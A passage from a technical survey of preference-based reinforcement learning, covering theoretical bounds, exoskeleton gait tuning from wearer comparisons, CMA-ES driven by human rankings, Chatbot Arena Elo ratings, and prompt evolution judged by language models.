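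The method fits a utility. It assumes that rewards add up over the steps of a run, and that the probability of preferring one run rises in a straight line with its lead in total reward. Regret here is the total reward lost by not using the best policy from the start. After T steps, it grows in the long run no faster than

S · √(2AT · ln A)

For one test problem, with six states and two actions, the formula gives a regret of about 10√T. Each pair of runs can add at most one to the regret, so with ten-step runs the formula improves on that limit only after about 2,000 comparisons. In simulations, the method was competitive with a similar one that received the true rewards.

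In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared runs without fitting a reward. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. In each state, a dueling bandit algorithm picks two actions. The program tries each action, follows the best policy found so far for the remaining steps, and the judge names the better run. This resembles the older action-ranking method, because the two runs start in the same state and differ in one choice.

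The first version needs a simulator that can start in any state. The second finds its own way to each state by giving itself an artificial reward for arriving there. With strong stochastic transitivity, both come within ε of the best average reward after a number of comparisons on the order of

H²SA · ln(S/δ) / ε²

The researchers tested the second version on a four-by-four grid, where a run takes six moves, each right or down. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives more than 100,000 comparisons, even without the logarithm and constant factors. In the experiment, the program almost always found the best policy with only 30 to 120 runs when the simulated judge made hardly any mistakes. The formula therefore greatly overestimates how many comparisons this task needs.

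It also makes the strong assumption that whenever one policy has a higher average reward than another, its win probability exceeds one half by at least a fixed multiple of the difference in average reward. This fails for policies that win rarely but by a lot. For example, a policy that earns 1 in a tenth of its runs and 0 in the rest has a higher average than one that always earns 0.01, but it wins only a tenth of the comparisons between them. The assumption also rules out circular preferences. Xu and colleagues did not pursue the von Neumann winner because finding it usually involves an exponential number of policies.

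Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, returned to drawing two policies from probability distributions. Their program starts with a stored set of comparisons and is designed to end with a good policy, however poorly the policies it tries along the way perform. They criticise learned reward models as easy to misspecify and exploit, yet their program fits a distribution over reward models. It assumes a Bradley–Terry judge and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

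After K new comparisons, the final policy's shortfall is at most on the order of √(S²AH³/K), ignoring logarithms, so halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons. According to the printed theorem, the shortfall also shrinks exponentially with the number of stored comparisons, and problems with more states don't require more of them. This cannot be true in general because, for example, 400 comparisons of one-step runs involve at most 800 starting states, so they cannot reveal the best action in each of 1,000 unrelated states.

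In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied larger problems and showed that learning from feedback about whole runs can require many more runs than learning from feedback at every step. They constructed a two-step problem whose reward has d unknown parameters. The number of runs needed grows with d² when the program receives a reward after every step, but exponentially with d when it receives only a total at the end. They also showed that a program can get stuck if it first fits a reward model and then uses that model to guide exploration, because it may never visit the states that would correct the model. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and value predictions together.

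| Work | Use of comparisons | Guarantee, ignoring logarithms | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novoseller and colleagues | Fits a utility | Regret of order S√(AT) in the long run | Rewards add up; win probability is linear in their difference |
| Xu and colleagues | Compares directly | H²SA/ε² comparisons | A higher average brings proportionally more wins; strong transitivity |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Fits a utility | Shortfall of order √(S²AH³/K) | Bradley–Terry judge; known features |
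| Chen, Jia and colleagues | Fits a utility | Runs grow with H³/ε² and with the difficulty of covering the states | Bradley–Terry judge; known families of reward and value functions |

### Asking the person inside the robot

Comparisons suit exoskeletons because nobody has a formula for comfort. The Atalante exoskeleton moves its wearer's legs with 12 motorised joints. The wearer does not have to make an effort to walk, so energy use is a poor guide to comfort.

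In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) looked for the most comfortable step length for three able-bodied people, from 15 options between 8 and 18 centimetres. Each person walked 20 trials and, after every trial but the first, said whether it felt better or worse than the one before, or that they had no preference. This gave at most 19 comparisons per person, plus any requests they made for longer or shorter steps.

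The program needed so few answers because it fitted a smooth utility curve. It assumed that similar step lengths feel similar, so each answer also gave information about neighbouring lengths. A preference-based race makes no such assumption. With 15 candidates and the error probability used in the cancer experiments, it would need more than 20 runs of each gait to decide between two, even if one always felt better.

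After the trials, each person walked with the gaits that the program had rated best, average and worst, without knowing the ratings. All three people ranked the gaits in the program's order, which would happen by chance once in 216 times. One participant repeated the experiment with two pairs of parameters, and the results were again consistent. This coarse test shows that the program's ratings separated good gaits from bad ones, but not that its top-rated gait was better than similar gaits.

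A follow-up, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), tuned six parameters for six able-bodied people. Ten values for each parameter would give a million gaits, too many for the program to update its estimates for all of them after every answer. So in each round it considered only the gaits on a random line through the best one so far, plus those the person had already tried or suggested. In simulations with six parameters, it found good settings in about 20 rounds when it also received suggestions. Most people's choices fitted a measure of stability in motion, but one person's fitted measures that favour static stability.

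Someone other than the wearer can also judge the walking. *POLAR* (2022) describes using the same kind of learning to tune a two-legged robot and a powered prosthesis, and notes that people can easily watch two walks and pick the better one.

### CMA-ES with human rankings

The later work closest to PB-EDPS is *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026). It addresses a practical problem with CMA-ES. The candidates lie close to one mean, so people struggle to tell them apart and rank them unreliably. The new version works as follows:

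1. Draw many candidates from the usual normal distribution.
2. Group them into as many clusters as the person will see, and show the movement at the centre of each.
3. Update the mean and covariance from the person's ranking.

The program also keeps a linear estimate of the person's preferences and uses it to show a "predicted best" movement on request. It chooses the next candidates using only the rankings, not this estimate.

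The method doesn't race candidates against each other. It treats each one as a fixed movement, so one viewing is enough, whereas PB-EDPS had to run each policy many times because the results varied. The search is also easier because the method looks for a preferred movement among features learned from 1,000 handovers or 1,500 gestures, rather than a policy that reacts to changing states.

Fourteen people taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to express happiness, sadness and anger. They ranked three movements at a time. The arm's movements lasted nine seconds and had four features, while the social robot's lasted five seconds and had six. Each person tried the new method, plain CMA-ES and a method that picks the most informative questions.

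| Average rating, from 0 to 8 | New method | Plain CMA-ES | Most informative questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot adapted to me | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Easy to use | 5.5 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

Participants also preferred the new method overall, though its ease of use did not differ significantly from that of the informative questions. These ratings concern the experience of teaching, and the study did not test whether the final movements were better.

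In a simulation, 100 artificial users each gave 30 rankings of four candidates, equivalent to 180 pairwise comparisons per user. A PB-EDPS search with the published settings could use about 2.5 million comparisons. The informative questions gave the most accurate estimate of the users' preferences when there were four features, and the new method did when there were 32. The new method's average accuracy over the 30 rankings still fell from 0.88 with four features to 0.52 with 32, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

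### Public votes on language models

Public arenas compare policies on a much larger scale. In Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed language models and votes for one or declares a tie. Each model is a policy and each answer is a rollout, so a vote is a comparison like those in the race. Votes from many visitors on many questions give an estimate of one model's win probability against another.

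Arenas turn votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, rescaled as in chess. A model with rating R should win this share of its contests against one with rating Q:

1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. The Elo system adjusts both ratings after every vote. With a typical step size of 32, the winner of a contest between equally rated models gains 16 points. Recent votes affect Elo ratings more than old ones, so the order of the votes matters. Fitting the formula to all votes at once makes the ratings independent of that order.

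Small leads are unreliable without many votes. A model 100 points ahead should win 64 percent of its contests, and about 50 direct votes are enough to distinguish this from an even match at the usual 95 percent level. A model ten points ahead should win 51.4 percent, and distinguishing that from an even match takes about 4,600 votes.

Even with many votes, ratings cannot represent circular preferences, just as reward models cannot. If the site matches some pairs in a circle more often than others, the order depends on which pairs it matched most. Selective publishing can also inflate ratings. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, each with a typical rating error of ten points, and publishes only the highest rating, luck alone would add about 15 points.

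Voters can also reward the wrong qualities. A visitor who asks a medical question may be unable to check the answers and may choose the one that sounds more confident. An arena rating therefore measures which answers visitors prefer, and these may not be the correct ones.

### Evolving prompts with a model as judge

A language model acting as the judge can make enough comparisons to guide a long search. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons in programs that repeatedly rewrite a prompt or a piece of code and keep the improvements. The prompt serves as the policy's parameters because it determines how an otherwise fixed model behaves.

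Such programs normally accept a new version if it scores higher on labelled examples. Liu and colleagues instead showed a judge the outputs of the old and new versions on three examples, and accepted the new version if it won at least as many verdicts as the old one. Their most thorough variant, Soft Elo, also compared each new version with three others and used Elo ratings to choose which version to modify next. This took 12 verdicts per new version.

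They report that, in all 20 combinations of model and task in their main test of prompts, the best of six comparison-based variants matched or beat the method that used scores. This makes the comparisons look better than they are, because the best variant was picked after seeing the test results. In the 12 combinations that used Qwen3 models, Soft Elo alone won six, tied one and lost five, once by nearly 18 percentage points. The researchers also used labelled examples to choose which version to test, so even Soft Elo relied partly on scores.

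Two related systems also use a model as the judge. *PrefPO* (2026) improves prompts using the judge's choices and written criticism. *Duel-Evolve* (2026) evolves individual answers and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the judge's verdicts. *Duel-Evolve* reached 94.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark, over 20 percentage points above the strongest alternative tested. According to the paper, the method amplifies any systematic bias in the judge, such as a preference for confident answers over correct ones.

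None of these systems changes the language model's weights, as Qiu and colleagues did with numerical scores.

### When direct comparison is practical

In the studies with people, someone could judge nearly every run. An exoskeleton wearer has to walk each trial anyway, so asking which trial felt better adds little work. A reward model's ability to score millions of unseen runs is therefore much less useful in these studies than in a simulator or video game, where producing a run takes almost no effort.

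Comparing whole policies directly limits how many parameters can be tuned. The human studies tuned between one and six, and a person who gives 20 or 30 answers can't explore many more without a fitted utility or a good set of features. In the CMA-ES simulation, the same number of rankings gave less accurate results with 32 features than with four.

People can also compare only a few candidates at a time. Exoskeleton users had trouble remembering more than two trials, and the robot study limited each ranking to three movements for the same reason. An arena can handle many models because it spreads the comparisons over many visitors and only ranks existing models, not new candidates in every generation.

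The judge must also experience enough of the run to notice what matters. Five seconds are enough to judge a gesture, but comfort may change over a longer walk. This is one reason to let the wearers decide when to end each trial, as the 2019 study did.

Finally, one run has to be typical of the policy. A recorded gesture is the same every time, and an exoskeleton's gait probably varies little between trials. Simulated cancer patients can live or die under the same policy, so a single comparison is weak evidence of which policy is better. Direct comparison by people has worked best where outcomes hardly vary, but Busa-Fekete and his co-authors designed their race for policies whose outcomes vary from run to run.
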